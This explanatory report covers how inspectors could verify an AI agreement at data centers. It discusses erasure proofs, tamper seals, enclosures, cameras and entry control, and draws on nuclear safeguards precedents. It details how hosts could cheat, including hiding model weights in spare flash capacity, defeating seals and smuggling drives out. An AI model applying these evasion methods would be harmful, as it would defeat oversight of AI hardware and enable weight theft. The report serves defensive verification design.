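Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in the drive's index and leaves the data in place. The verifier also can't rely on the host's own software to report that a drive is empty. To address this problem in small embedded devices, Perito and Tsudik introduced the "proof of secure erasure" in 2010. The verifier has the device fill its entire memory with random data, then asks for that data back. Random data can't be compressed, so a machine with 16 TB of storage that is holding 16 TB of random data has no room for anything else.

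The verifier asks for the data at randomly chosen locations, with a deadline for each answer, rather than reading everything back. If the host has kept 5% of the space for a hidden file, each request has a 5% chance of hitting missing data, and 100 requests will expose the host more than 99% of the time.

*Memory Wipes*, samdorey's account of tests in 2026 at the engineering firm Amodo Design, estimates that sending the 500 TB of random data needed for one rack would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link. The Amodo team instead sends a short starting value, or seed, from which the machine generates the data itself.

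This creates an opportunity to cheat, because the host could throw the data away and generate the requested piece again when asked. The team's method makes that too slow. The machine computes a long series of values, called labels, and each label is a hash that depends on earlier ones:

label of n = hash(n, labels of the earlier steps that feed into n)

Nobody can compute a late label without first computing the ones it depends on. The machine stores only labels that would take many steps to rebuild and discards the rest. In one calculation, it had to compute about 2,000 labels for each one it kept.

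The method is secure if the host can't rebuild a label before the deadline. In the tests the processor computed 40.9 million hashes per second, or 40,900 within the 1-millisecond deadline the team assumed. Rebuilding a label took at least 65,536 hashes. That margin is thin, because a host with a processor twice as fast could cheat in time. The verifier could widen it by shortening the deadline, since reading from memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and a network switch adds only microseconds.

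### How long erasure takes

The team tested the method on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. Treating 130 GiB of memory as one block would have taken about 61 hours, but dividing it into smaller blocks made the process much faster. Scaling up from this test gives an estimate of 43 minutes for the working memory of a four-chip compute tray in Nvidia's newer GB200 system.

Solid-state drives take much longer to fill. The team tested a 1 TB drive whose advertised write speed was 4,000 MB per second. The speed dropped sharply after about 12 GiB had been written. The average over the whole drive was 160 MiB per second, so filling it took about an hour and 35 minutes. From this, samdorey estimates that filling the 15 TB of drives in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours. Writing to several drives at once, or using newer drives, should reduce this time.

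These are early results. samdorey has already corrected the first published figures, which left out part of the security requirement, and nobody has measured the times on a GB200. The working draft gives similar figures for a pod (a group of racks with a few hundred chips), with tens of minutes for working memory and hours for drives. But it links to Amodo's tests, so it isn't independent confirmation.

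Suppose a cluster has 1,000 GB200 trays, or 4,000 chips, and each tray has about 1.7 TB of working memory and 15 TB of drives. Each tray generates its own random data, so 1,000 trays take no longer than one.

| What the host fills | Data across the cluster | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 1,700 TB | 43 minutes |
| Drives, one after another in each tray | 15,000 TB | about 24 hours |
| Drives, all at once in each tray | 15,000 TB | about 6 hours |

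The last row assumes that the trays generate data for the drives as fast as they do for working memory. At that rate, generating the data would be slower than writing it to eight drives in parallel. Sending all 16,700 TB from outside over a single 400-gigabit link would take nearly four days.

The verifier could then ask each tray 100 questions. If the host had hidden a 1 TB model on one tray, the model would occupy 6% of the space there, and the verifier would almost certainly find it. If the host had spread the model over all 1,000 trays, the verifier would have the same chance of finding a piece, because it would be asking 100,000 questions in total. At 32 bytes per answer, the replies would total 3.2 MB.

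### Where data could survive

The random data can't overwrite the software that does the erasing. samdorey expects this to leave less than 1 GiB per system that isn't overwritten. Although that seems negligible next to a 1 TB model, it adds up to roughly 1 TB across 1,000 trays. After the test, inspectors could cut the power for several minutes to clear what remains in working memory, then check the drives again to confirm that the host had not moved any data onto them.

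Flash drives are a harder problem because they contain more memory than they report to the computer, as spares to replace cells that wear out. If the spare capacity were 7%, the 15 TB of drives in a single tray could hide a little over 1 TB, and every visible location would still pass the test. A host could also alter a drive to report less capacity than it had. The working draft lists leftover flash capacity among its open questions. Inspectors could open a sample of drives and compare the memory chips inside with the declared capacity, or have the host destroy the old drives and install new ones that the inspectors pick at random from a large stock. Network switches also contain memory, and samdorey's team has not yet worked out how to erase it.

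A machine could also pass the test by fetching answers from a neighbor. If inspectors erased one drive after another, the host could keep moving its hidden file to whichever drive they weren't testing. All the machines therefore have to be full at the same time, with the links to the outside unplugged. The 1-millisecond deadline in Amodo's tests would not alone prevent this kind of cheating, since a signal in optical fiber can reach a machine almost 100 km away and return in that time.

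A much shorter deadline could in principle distinguish local memory from another server's. The working draft gives 70 to 200 nanoseconds for a local read and 1 to 2 microseconds for a fetch from another server, but its author knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell the two apart. Timing doesn't help for drives, because even a very fast drive needs about 3 microseconds, longer than it takes to fetch the data from another server's working memory.

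Full erasure stops the cluster, so the host won't want to repeat it often. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a less disruptive check, in which a chip responds to randomly timed queries about a block of data in its memory while it keeps doing other work. If the host has moved the block elsewhere, the responses should arrive late. This check could run between inspections, but it would not reveal what was in the rest of the memory.

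An erasure test cannot cover a drive that the host removed the day before the inventory. Inspectors can look for empty slots and compare the drives with purchase records, but a host that prepared carefully could have filled the slots and falsified the records.

### Removing failed parts

The inventory changes whenever technicians replace a broken part. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States, where technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a cluster of 4,000 chips would need 18 replacements a year, and one of 100,000 chips would need more than one a day.

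A chip's working memory loses its contents without power, so the main risk with a broken chip is that somebody repairs it and uses it elsewhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction. The circuit boards should be destroyed too, because they usually carry a little flash memory, which is far too small for the weights but could easily hold a 32-byte encryption key.

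Drives keep their data without power, and inspectors can't run an erasure test on a broken one. The host may also report a working drive as broken. Inspectors should therefore treat every outgoing drive as if it contained the weights. They would match its serial number to the baseline, photograph it and watch it go through a shredder inside the boundary. The fragments have to be very small, since 1 TB fits on a fingernail-sized card. Encrypted drives would still have to be shredded, since the host may have kept the key.

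The host would have to stop returning failed drives to the manufacturer, or invite the manufacturer's engineers to examine them on site. Replacement parts need the same checks as the original equipment before anyone installs them. To keep deliveries rare, the host could store a year's supply of spares inside the boundary and have the inspectors check them all on the first day.

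## Sealing racks, servers and cables

After the first inventory, inspectors seal the equipment they have checked. A seal has to show damage when somebody opens it. It also has to be hard to copy, or the host could cut it off, alter the server and fit an identical one before the inspectors returned.

### Types of seal

The IAEA has used its metal seal since 1966, when it adapted a design from the US Internal Revenue Service, according to Sandia National Laboratories. The inspector threads a wire through the hasp of a door or lid, secures both ends inside a small metal cup and snaps the cap shut. Opening the door then requires cutting the wire or forcing the cup. Scratches and solder marks make the inside of each cup unique, but inspectors can't see them without taking the seal apart. The IAEA acknowledged in 1977 that its inspectors could not recognize a counterfeit in the field, which is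 why they send used seals back to Vienna. The materials cost about a dollar per seal, but examining the returned seals takes the work of about two people, according to the trade journal NEI Magazine. The examiners judge partly by touch, so their findings are somewhat subjective.

The COBRA seal has a loop of many thin optical fibers instead of a wire. As the inspector closes the seal, a blade inside severs some of the fibers at random. Light sent through the loop then comes out as a pattern of bright spots, which the inspector photographs. On the next visit, the inspector takes another photograph and compares the two on site. To hide a cut in the loop, a host would have to rejoin the fibers so precisely that the same spots lit up. A COBRA seal costs about $100.

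Electronic seals also use a fiber loop, but they monitor the light and record the date, time and duration of every opening. Sandia describes one model, the Electro-Optical Sealing System, that runs for three years on a battery and logs attempts to open its own case. It authenticates its data with a secret key. Electronic seals can cost a few thousand dollars each.

The IAEA's 1998 requirements for such seals called for loops up to 100 meters long. A loop that long could pass through the doors of a whole row of racks, although it wouldn't show which door someone had opened. Some models transmit by radio, but wired versions would suit a cluster better because the host will have just removed every wireless part from the hall.

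The IAEA's newer field-verifiable seal is made of aluminum and polycarbonate and has a unique etched pattern. When fitting it, the inspector takes three reference photographs with a special reader. On later visits, the inspector photographs the seal again and gets the result on site. According to NEI Magazine, the agency began with pilot use and intends the new seal to replace all its metal ones. The new seal would be more practical than the metal ones at a site with thousands of servers, because sending every seal abroad for examination would be very slow.

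### How people defeat seals

Defeating a seal means opening it and then leaving it, or a replacement, in a condition that passes the usual inspection. Roger Johnston's team, first at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne, spent more than fifteen years finding ways to do this. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia covered 94 seals and were already concerned about tampering with computers and storage media. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) added results for 198 more seals.

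Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2008) gives the fullest figures. It summarizes the team's detailed studies of 244 seals, about 19% of which played a role in nuclear safeguards. The team found between one and eight successful attacks on every seal, 393 in total. A well-practiced person working alone carried out the attacks with low-tech methods, and the team timed them in minutes.

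More expensive seals gave little extra protection. Prices varied by a factor of 10,000, but the correlation between price and attack time was only 0.10, so price accounted for about 1% of the variation in attack time. Each additional dollar added 0.3 seconds on average, so an extra $1,000 would add five minutes.

For seals on AI clusters, whether an attack leaves traces that an inspector would find matters more than how long the attack takes. A five-minute delay might matter to a thief at a container port, but a host's own technicians could spend all night with a server if no camera covered it, and a state could easily obtain seals to practice on.

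More encouragingly, the team judged that 60% of the attacks had simple and inexpensive countermeasures and another 27% had feasible ones that were harder or more expensive, leaving 13% with no practical countermeasure. Most of the simple countermeasures involved changing how inspectors install and check a seal, and the team found that inspectors do better if they know the likely attacks and have seen examples. Inspectors of AI clusters could train on seals that colleagues had already opened and closed again. The percentages are the team's judgment of which countermeasures are possible, not results from trials in which inspectors used them against new attackers.

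Argonne also identified a basic weakness in ordinary seals. Once a seal has detected an opening, it has to preserve the evidence until an inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to hide or erase it. The team's alternative, the "anti-evidence" seal, starts with secret information that shows nobody has opened it. Opening the seal erases the information, so the attacker has nothing to hide and can't make a convincing copy. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Anti-Evidence Seals* (2006) presents four designs and claims that they avoid the fundamental vulnerabilities of ordinary seals. That is the inventors' own assessment, and an attack by an independent team would be a better test.

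Rival states have discussed these weaknesses before. *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that Johnston's team presented its work in Moscow to a joint US-Russian working group on tamper-indicating devices. The two sides to an AI agreement could similarly let each other's specialists attack a seal before adopting it.

### Guarding the whole surface

A seal on a rack's door does not reveal a hole drilled in the rack's side. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) describes housings designed to show such tampering and notes that researchers have paid them less attention than seals.

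Some enclosures have a surface that is hard to repair. Anodized aluminum has a thin oxide layer, and a cut exposes the metal underneath, which looks different. The IAEA paints its equipment cabinets with a powder process that makes repairs easier to spot. Manufacturers can also embed shiny mineral particles in a clear coating. The particles settle in a random arrangement that even the manufacturer can't reproduce, so an inspector can photograph it and check it against the photograph later. The method works on a seal or a small housing, but Smartt and Gastelum consider it unworkable for a large cabinet panel, because the inspector would have to compare too much surface in too much detail.

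Sandia has developed a material that makes the damage more obvious. It contains beads soaked in a chemical that turns brown on contact with oxygen. According to NEI Magazine, the reaction can't be reversed, and the stain starts to appear within about an hour and is very easy to see within a day. An inspector could notice the stain without a reference photograph, and a camera in the room might show it sooner. Manufacturers would have to assemble the material in an oxygen-free atmosphere, which could raise its price.

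Servers belong to the host, which may not want anyone to coat them. Inspectors can instead check metal cases with eddy currents, small electric currents that an instrument induces in the metal. Drilling, plugging or re-welding changes how the currents flow, so a second measurement won't match the first. But inspectors have to reach the surface, and in a full rack they can see little more than the front and back of each server.

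A conductive mesh can protect surfaces that nobody can see. The manufacturer lines the enclosure with fine conductive tracks, and a circuit inside measures their resistance or capacitance. Drilling through a track changes the reading. The circuit needs a battery, because otherwise an attacker could disconnect the power before drilling. It must also store the alarm securely, since a skilled attacker might repair the track and restore the normal reading.

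The mesh can also serve as a physically unclonable function, a component whose random physical variations produce a secret number. The server derives a key from the mesh's exact electrical properties and uses it to sign messages. Drilling through the mesh changes those properties, so the server can no longer produce the key. This resembles Argonne's anti-evidence idea, because the attack destroys the proof that the enclosure was intact.

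### The radio fingerprint of a room

*Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, 2023) extended the unclonable function to a whole room. Radio waves reflect off the walls and everything inside, so moving or removing an object changes the signal that reaches a receiving antenna.

The host could record the correct signal and replay it after emptying the room, so the researchers added 20 small motorized mirrors. Before leaving, the verifier records the signal for many random combinations of mirror positions and keeps the list secret. Later the verifier sends the host one of those combinations. The host has to turn the mirrors, measure the signal and reply within a short time. If the reply is close to the recorded signal, the verifier accepts it and doesn't use that combination again. The verifier can also send decoy combinations that aren't on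 the list, since the host can't tell the difference.

The researchers tested the method in a steel container 6 meters long that held empty drums. Over four weeks, repeated measurements of the same combination stayed close together and differed clearly from those of other combinations. Moving a drum by about 1 millimeter produced a detectable change. Each mirror had at least eight distinguishable positions, so the total number of combinations was at least:

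8^20 ≈ 10^18

Each measurement took 0.4 seconds, and recording every possible one would take more than ten billion years. An attacker would do better to record some and train a neural network to predict the rest. With 20 mirrors, the team's network still failed after training on more than a million measurements. The researchers extrapolate that about 11 million would be enough, and that collecting them would take about eight weeks. A host that controls a room for a year would have that much time, so the verifier would need more mirrors. The researchers say the training data required rises steeply with the number of mirrors.

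Tobisch and colleagues name data centers as a possible application, but they tested their method in a storeroom where nothing was supposed to move. Technicians enter a working data hall every day, and each replaced server or rerouted cable would require new reference measurements. The method would also put a radio transmitter in a hall where inspectors were listening for hidden transmitters. It seems better suited to a store of spare parts or a locked room of monitoring equipment.

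Other researchers have applied the principle to individual computers. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes antennas inside a computer case that detect an inserted object by its effect on the signal, though moving fans also disturb the signal. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) adds an adjustable reflecting surface, which helped the system tolerate fans and reduced the bandwidth it needed from several gigahertz to as little as 20 megahertz.

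### A secure enclosure for AI chips

The most detailed proposal for AI hardware is in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research funding agency ARIA. The report proposes putting AI chips in a secure enclosure together with a small processor that checks how the chips are used. The enclosure could be tamper-evident, which means inspectors can see that somebody has broken in, or tamper-responsive, which means it also erases keys or permanently disables the chips.

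Evidence of tampering may be enough against misuse of computing power, because inspectors can stop the misuse. Nobody can undo the copying of weights, so an enclosure that erases the decryption key before an attacker reaches it protects weights much better than evidence alone. Petrie and Aarne expect active sensors to respond within milliseconds, while deriving a key from a mesh can take seconds. They also suggest that each enclosure regularly send an "all OK" signal, and that inspectors investigate any enclosure that stops sending it.

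An enclosure that detects tampering could disable the chip inside it, for example with a high-voltage discharge, one-time switches built into the chip, or a small charge of material that burns very hot. All of these methods make false alarms expensive. If one enclosure in a thousand gave a false alarm each year, a cluster of 12,500 servers would lose twelve or thirteen a year. A host would probably accept the erasure of keys more readily, since the verifier and host could restore them after an investigation.

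Cooling limits the design because an Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts. Petrie and Aarne see two places for the protective layer. It can lie between the chip and its cooler, where it has to be very thin and conduct heat very well, or it can surround both. If it surrounds both, the enclosure has to let air or liquid through without leaving an opening for tools. For air, they suggest a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path. Liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside.

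Small enclosures of this kind already protect the security modules that hold encryption keys for banks and other organizations. At the time of the report, only four devices held the highest US certification for physical protection, all from IBM or Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but say the cost of defeating each additional device is difficult to estimate. They estimate that adapting tamper-evident methods to AI servers would take 2 to 10 person-years of work, and think a design could be ready to deploy in one to three years.

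Several groups are working on tamper protection for AI hardware, but they have mostly published proposals and descriptions of their own work. In a recruitment post, jonathan h wrote that the company TamperSec's enclosures prevent modifications to AI chips down to the nanometer scale. A project listed in the PL Network directory reports having demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware at security workshops. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) proposed a tamper-detection system for AI chips and described it as ready for immediate deployment. A rival state would want to see such an enclosure survive attacks by its own specialists while the servers inside ran at full power.

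### Choosing what to seal

Inspectors can't seal every screw in a cluster, and the host has to be able to run the cluster. The table lists suggested items to protect and ways to protect them.

| Item | What the host could do if it were unprotected | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Server cases | Add a drive or radio, read data from internal connectors | Seal on the lid, eddy-current check of a sample |
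| Unused ports | Plug in a drive or another cable | Blocking plug with a particle tag |
| Cable trays | Splice in a branch that avoids the monitoring equipment | Metal conduit with sealed joints, or a fiber loop along the tray |
| Spare-parts stores | Replace a checked part with an altered one | Electronic seal on the door, radio fingerprint of the room |
| The verifier's instruments | Feed them false data or alter their records | Housing lined with a conductive mesh |

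Cables are harder to protect than boxes. Inspectors of nuclear plants sometimes run an instrument's cable through metal conduit and check the conduit by eye, but Sandia's course says they need a better method. In an AI cluster, the cables that lead to the monitoring equipment at the boundary matter most. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose for recording a cluster's traffic relies on physical monitoring to ensure that no traffic bypasses it. A branch spliced into the cables between the servers and the gateway would let traffic go unrecorded, even if no one tampered with the servers.

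Seals on server cases also protect the software checks that run inside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* relies on secure boot, a startup procedure that loads only approved software, and counts switching it off as tampering. Unless the hardware is fully tamper-proof, that approach requires random inspections to detect physical changes.

Where possible, inspectors should place seals so that routine work doesn't break them. Technicians often need to replace fans, power supplies and network cables, and on many servers they can do this without opening the main case. A seal on the lid over the chips and memory would not prevent this work or block the air vents, though a vent wide enough to admit a cable needs a grille.

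The cost of the seals themselves should be acceptable. An eight-chip AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so even a $3,000 electronic seal would add about 1% to its price. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate 1–2% in added costs in typical circumstances, and about 5% if regulations required it. The labor of breaking and replacing seals could be a larger burden.

### How often repairs would break seals

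Meta's training run for Llama 3, its leading language model of 2024, shows how often AI chips can fail. The company recorded 148 chip faults in 54 days on 16,384 chips. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, the same rate would give:

148 ÷ 54 × 100,000 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 17 faults a day

That is about 6% of the chips a year. The US supercomputing center that Avellar and Grunewald cite replaced only 0.45% of its chips a year. Technicians can clear many faults by resetting a chip or restarting the server, which may explain much of the difference. The center may also have used its chips less heavily than Meta did.

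If fixing every fault meant breaking a seal, inspectors would have to replace about 6,100 seals a year at this one site, almost a quarter of the number the IAEA verified worldwide in 2023. Repairs to memory, drives and circuit boards would add to the total.

The size of the enclosure also affects the burden. Petrie and Aarne consider boundaries ranging from a single chip to a whole data center. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around particular chips, but they are more likely to contain a fault. A 100,000-chip cluster with Llama 3's fault rate would have the following intervals between chip faults.

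| Enclosure | Number needed | Average time between faults in one enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 100,000 | 16 years |
| Server with 8 chips | 12,500 | 2 years |
| Rack with 72 chips | 1,389 | 12 weeks |
| Whole hall | 1 | 1.4 hours |

Petrie and Aarne would prefer enclosures that stay closed permanently. If faults occur independently, about 14% of eight-chip servers would go four years without a fault at the Llama 3 rate, compared with 87% at the supercomputing center's replacement rate. Anyone designing a permanently closed server would need to know which rate applied to its chips.

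The host could also install more chips than it needs and leave broken ones in place. This is easier in racks where every chip connects to central switches, as in Nvidia's 72-chip systems. Google's AI chips connect to their neighbors in a grid, so a single failure can disrupt the routes between the others.

Technicians could also do the repairs in batches. If 17 servers failed each day, an average of about 60 servers, or 0.5% of the cluster, would be waiting for repair with weekly visits, and about 250, or 2%, with monthly visits. A host might accept that lost capacity in exchange for fewer inspections. In a large training run, however, each failure can interrupt many other servers until spare ones take over.

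Repairs also give the host a chance to disguise tampering. It could report a fault to get access to a healthy server, or to have the broken seal removed from a server it had already opened. Inspectors should examine the seal before every repair. The quickest procedure is to swap the server for a checked and sealed spare, then move the faulty one to a repair room inside the monitored boundary. Technicians can work on it there under supervision without delaying the rest of the cluster. For short gaps, such as the night between a repair and the inspector's next visit, the IAEA has adhesive seals designed to last 24 hours or less.

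### Checking a sample of the seals

Inspectors who visit a site with 12,500 sealed servers will usually check a random sample, as they do when they examine chips for the first inventory. If N is the total number of servers, k the number that somebody has opened, and n the number that inspectors pick at random, then each opened server has a probability of 1 − n/N of not being picked. The chance of finding at least one is therefore approximately:

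1 − (1 − n/N)^k

The table shows the results for 12,500 servers.

| Servers opened | Chance of finding one with 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 11,875 |
| 10 | 22% | about 3,200 |
| 125 (1%) | 95% | about 300 |
| 625 (5%) | over 99.9% | about 60 |

To divert a useful amount of computing power, a host would have to tamper with many servers. Even 125 servers contain only 1,000 chips, and checking 300 seals would probably expose tampering on that scale. Petrie and Aarne similarly argue that a host would find it hard to defeat even imperfect seals on a large share of its chips without being noticed.

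The host might need to open only one server to steal the weights, because a single machine that runs the model can hold all of them in memory. With 300 checks, the inspectors would have a 2.4% chance of picking that server. If they drew a new sample every month and the broken seal stayed in place, their chance over a year would rise to about 25%, but by then the host could have copied the weights months earlier. Scher and Thiergart likewise expect it to be easier to verify that a site is secure enough to prevent chip theft than to verify the much higher security that weights require.

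These figures hold only if inspectors recognize every opened seal they examine. If they recognize only half, the chance of catching a host that has opened 125 servers falls from 95% to 78%, and they would need about 600 checks to bring it back to 95%. A larger sample doesn't help if the host can defeat a seal without leaving a visible trace. A verifier with a limited budget may therefore gain more from having specialists attack its seals than from sending more inspectors.

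Electronic seals reduce the need for sampling, because software can read the logs of all 12,500 seals every day. The logs would show if any case had been opened through its lid, provided that the host couldn't defeat the seal. Inspectors would still have to sample the cases for drilled holes.

The host can also reduce the number of servers that would expose the full weights if opened. If it stored the complete files on only 50 servers and blocked every unused port, inspectors could check all 50 on each visit. But the servers that run the model, perhaps thousands of them, would still hold the weights in memory.

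## Cameras, entry control and what happens when the record breaks

A seal can show that somebody opened a server, but usually not who did it or what they brought in or took away. Cameras and entry controls supply that information, and also cover doors, corridors and people, which nobody can seal. For model weights, the record has to be nearly unbroken, because inspectors can't find out later whether someone copied them during a gap.

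### How a surveillance camera earns trust

The host owns the building, supplies the electricity and may be alone with the camera for months. An inspector therefore needs to be able to trust the images without relying on the host's good behavior.

The IAEA's current cameras have tamper-indicating housings. According to Fournier, a protected core inside each camera contains the image sensor, the critical electronics and the cryptographic secrets, and it reacts to attempts to break in. Three layers of cryptography protect the images. Richter explains that the protection has to start at the sensor. If the camera authenticates an image before it leaves the housing, any later alteration will be detected, so the cables and recorders behind the camera can be ordinary commercial products that local contractors repair.

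If the camera also numbers its images, a deleted one leaves a gap in the sequence. But a camera will sign a picture of a photograph that someone holds in front of its lens. Inspectors can make this harder by placing cameras so that each films another.

Long-lasting batteries keep the camera running if the host's power fails. If the link breaks, a camera with enough storage can keep the images and send them once the link is restored. The camera also sends reports on its own condition, which Richter calls state-of-health data, so that technicians can repair a fault before the next inspection. If the reports stop, inspectors should treat that as a fault.

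The interval between images depends on what could happen between them. In the late 1970s the IAEA's main system used film cameras that held 7,200 frames, enough for one picture every 18 minutes if inspectors were away for three months. Today's cameras take pictures at intervals from one second to ten minutes or more. Long intervals are acceptable in a fuel store because moving a cask requires a crane and takes a long time. In a data center, someone can walk past a camera in five seconds, so the cameras at doors would need the shortest interval.

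At one image a second, 100 cameras would produce 8.6 million images a day. Software can pick out the images that show movement, which Richter says can reduce the number by a factor of up to 20. That would still leave about 430,000. The reduction is greatest where little happens, so it would probably be smaller in a data hall, which technicians enter every day.

Inspectors then compare the images with what the operator declared. In a data center, the declarations would be repair tickets. If a ticket says that two technicians replaced a server in row 12 at 2 p.m., the images should show two people taking one server in and another out. Inspectors would need an explanation for any visit without a ticket or ticket without a visit.

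### Why inspectors pair a camera with a seal

Richter's list of equipment for nuclear sites includes both a camera and a seal for reactor cores, spent-fuel stores and shipping containers. Cameras and seals tend to fail in different ways. A failed lamp can blind a camera without affecting the seal. If someone opens and recloses a seal well enough to fool an inspector, the camera may still show them doing it.

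Inspectors can also link seals to cameras. At some spent-fuel stores, the operator's staff seal the casks themselves with electronic seals that trigger a camera to record images whenever a seal is attached or detached. The same arrangement would let a data center's technicians open a server for an urgent repair without waiting for an inspector, while still recording who opened it and what they did.

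A simple calculation shows what the second device adds. A camera that records 99.9% of the time misses about 8.8 hours a year. If an electronic seal on the same server is equally reliable and the two fail independently, the time when both are out is:

0.001 × 0.001 × 1 year ≈ 32 seconds a year

Across 100 such locations, that adds up to 53 minutes a year in which some location has no working device. But failures often have a shared cause. A single power cut that disabled both devices for an hour would leave a far longer gap than the 32 seconds, so the two devices need separate batteries and, ideally, different manufacturers. Duplication doesn't help if a government orders all the equipment removed, as North Korea and Iran have both done.

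### What entry control can catch at a data center

In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposed combining tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can access with verifiable access controls and the signed reports that chips produce about themselves. He says much of the technology exists but nobody has standardized it, and an agreement can't refer to equipment that lacks a precise specification. He made the proposal in a short conference talk, so it doesn't settle where the cameras should go or how guards should search people.

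A plausible arrangement would have a single staffed entrance for people, a separate loading dock for equipment, and alarms on the emergency exits. Door logs alone are weak evidence, because they record which badge opened a door, and people can lend badges or follow a colleague in. A small lobby with two doors that never open together can admit one person at a time while a camera records each face. The verifier would need its own guard in the lobby, or at least its own camera, since the host employs the other guards.

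| Event | What could catch it | How the host might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone carries out a server | Cameras, checks at the loading dock | Declare it as a failed part |
| Someone carries out loose chips | Bag searches, a new count | Replace them with look-alikes |
| Someone opens a case | Seal, camera on the row of racks | Block the camera's view and forge the seal |
| Someone brings in or takes out a drive | Searches, blocked ports | Hide a very small device |
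| Someone sends data through a cable | Nothing in this section | Use the existing network |

Entry control works best against the theft of hardware. An eight-chip server weighs more than 100 kg, so moving one takes at least two people or a lift. Loose chips are easier to hide, but a host needs many of them to gain much computing power. A recount would also reveal the loss.

Drives are a much harder problem. A common type of solid-state drive is 8 cm long, weighs about 10 grams and fits in a shirt pocket. It can store 4 TB, enough for four copies of a 1 TB model. A fingernail-sized memory card can also hold the model. It weighs less than a gram, and someone could hide it in a shoe or swallow it.

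X-ray machines can find a drive in a bag. For drives hidden on a person, security teams can use a non-linear junction detector, which transmits a radio signal and detects the echoes from semiconductors, even in a device that is switched off. It also responds to watches, key fobs and hearing aids, so staff would have to leave their own electronics outside. The site could provide work clothes without pockets.

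If 50 people leave the hall each day, guards will carry out about 18,000 searches a year. Suppose each search has a 95% chance of finding a hidden card. That would probably deter an employee stealing for money, who faces prison if caught. But a government copying its own model needs only one courier to get through, and each has a one in twenty chance.

It therefore makes sense to concentrate on the step before the search, when somebody connects the drive to a machine. Blocked ports and sealed cases make that difficult, and a camera on the row may show the attempt. The host can also batch repairs so that fewer people need to enter.

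Cameras, door logs and guards would not detect weights or other data leaving over the network, even if the records were complete and the guards honest, because nothing visible moves.

### Watching every exit at Votkinsk and Magna

The United States and the Soviet Union let each other station inspectors permanently at the gates of weapons plants. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The Soviet Union could still make the SS-25, a long-range missile with a stage that looked from the outside like one from the banned SS-20, so American inspectors had to check that the missiles leaving the assembly plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, were not SS-20s.

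The United States had no equivalent plant, so Soviet inspectors watched a former production site for Pershing missile motors at Magna, Utah. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's gate, day and night, for thirteen years, until monitoring under the treaty ended in 2001.

The inspectors stayed outside the production halls and measured vehicles leaving the site. They could inspect any vehicle large and heavy enough to carry a banned missile or its longest stage. At Votkinsk, they used an X-ray scanner to see part of each missile inside its closed canister. They could also patrol the perimeter to make sure no large vehicle left by another route.

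The monitoring arrangement survived at least one serious gap. In March 1990, during a dispute about how the scanner should work, the Soviet side moved several missiles out of Votkinsk before the Americans could scan them. The two governments later settled the dispute.

INF monitoring is an encouraging precedent for AI hardware because two rivals let each other station inspectors permanently at sensitive sites, and each kept most of its secrets because the inspectors saw only what came out. Inspectors at a data center's loading dock could similarly check every server and crate of chips that passes through.

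The INF Treaty's size threshold is less encouraging for model weights. An SS-20 weighed about 37 tonnes, so inspectors could ignore ordinary cars, briefcases and the thousands of workers who went home each evening. A drive is more than three million times lighter, so inspectors watching for one would have to search all of these.

### North Korea, 2002 and 2009

From 1994 the IAEA monitored a freeze on North Korea's plutonium program at Yongbyon, using seals, cameras and resident inspectors. About 8,000 spent fuel rods lay in a cooling pond there. In December 2002 North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out. They left on December 31, and in January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

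North Korea said later that it had reprocessed all the rods, and American visitors found the pond empty in January 2004. Outside experts estimated that the fuel contained about 25 kg of plutonium, roughly three significant quantities. Nobody could check how much of it the plant had recovered. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

IAEA inspectors returned in July 2007 to monitor a new shutdown, but North Korea expelled them in April 2009 and held another nuclear test the following month. Georgia Tech's *What happens when a country seeks to develop a peaceful nuclear energy program* describes how outsiders have since depended on satellite images, seismic readings and radioactive particles in the air.

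In 2002 the equipment gave a clear warning. Other governments knew within days that the fuel was no longer being monitored, and North Korea still needed months to extract the plutonium. Disabling the cameras in a data hall would give the same warning, but the host could finish copying the weights before the verifier's government met to discuss it. Copying also releases no particles and produces no seismic waves, so outsiders would have no such physical evidence to measure afterwards.

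### Iran, 2021 to 2026

The monitoring record of Iran's nuclear program broke in stages. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA monitored Iran's uranium stocks and the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In February 2021, almost three years after the United States left the deal, Iran stopped carrying out its commitments and ended much of this access. The agency's cameras continued recording under a temporary arrangement, but Iran kept the recordings.

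Monitoring equipment becomes less useful over time if nobody services it. That September the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that Iran was not responding to requests for access to the equipment, and that his confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge had fallen significantly, according to Crisis Group. In November he said the agency could not finish restoring surveillance elsewhere without access to a workshop at Karaj, according to The Jerusalem Post.

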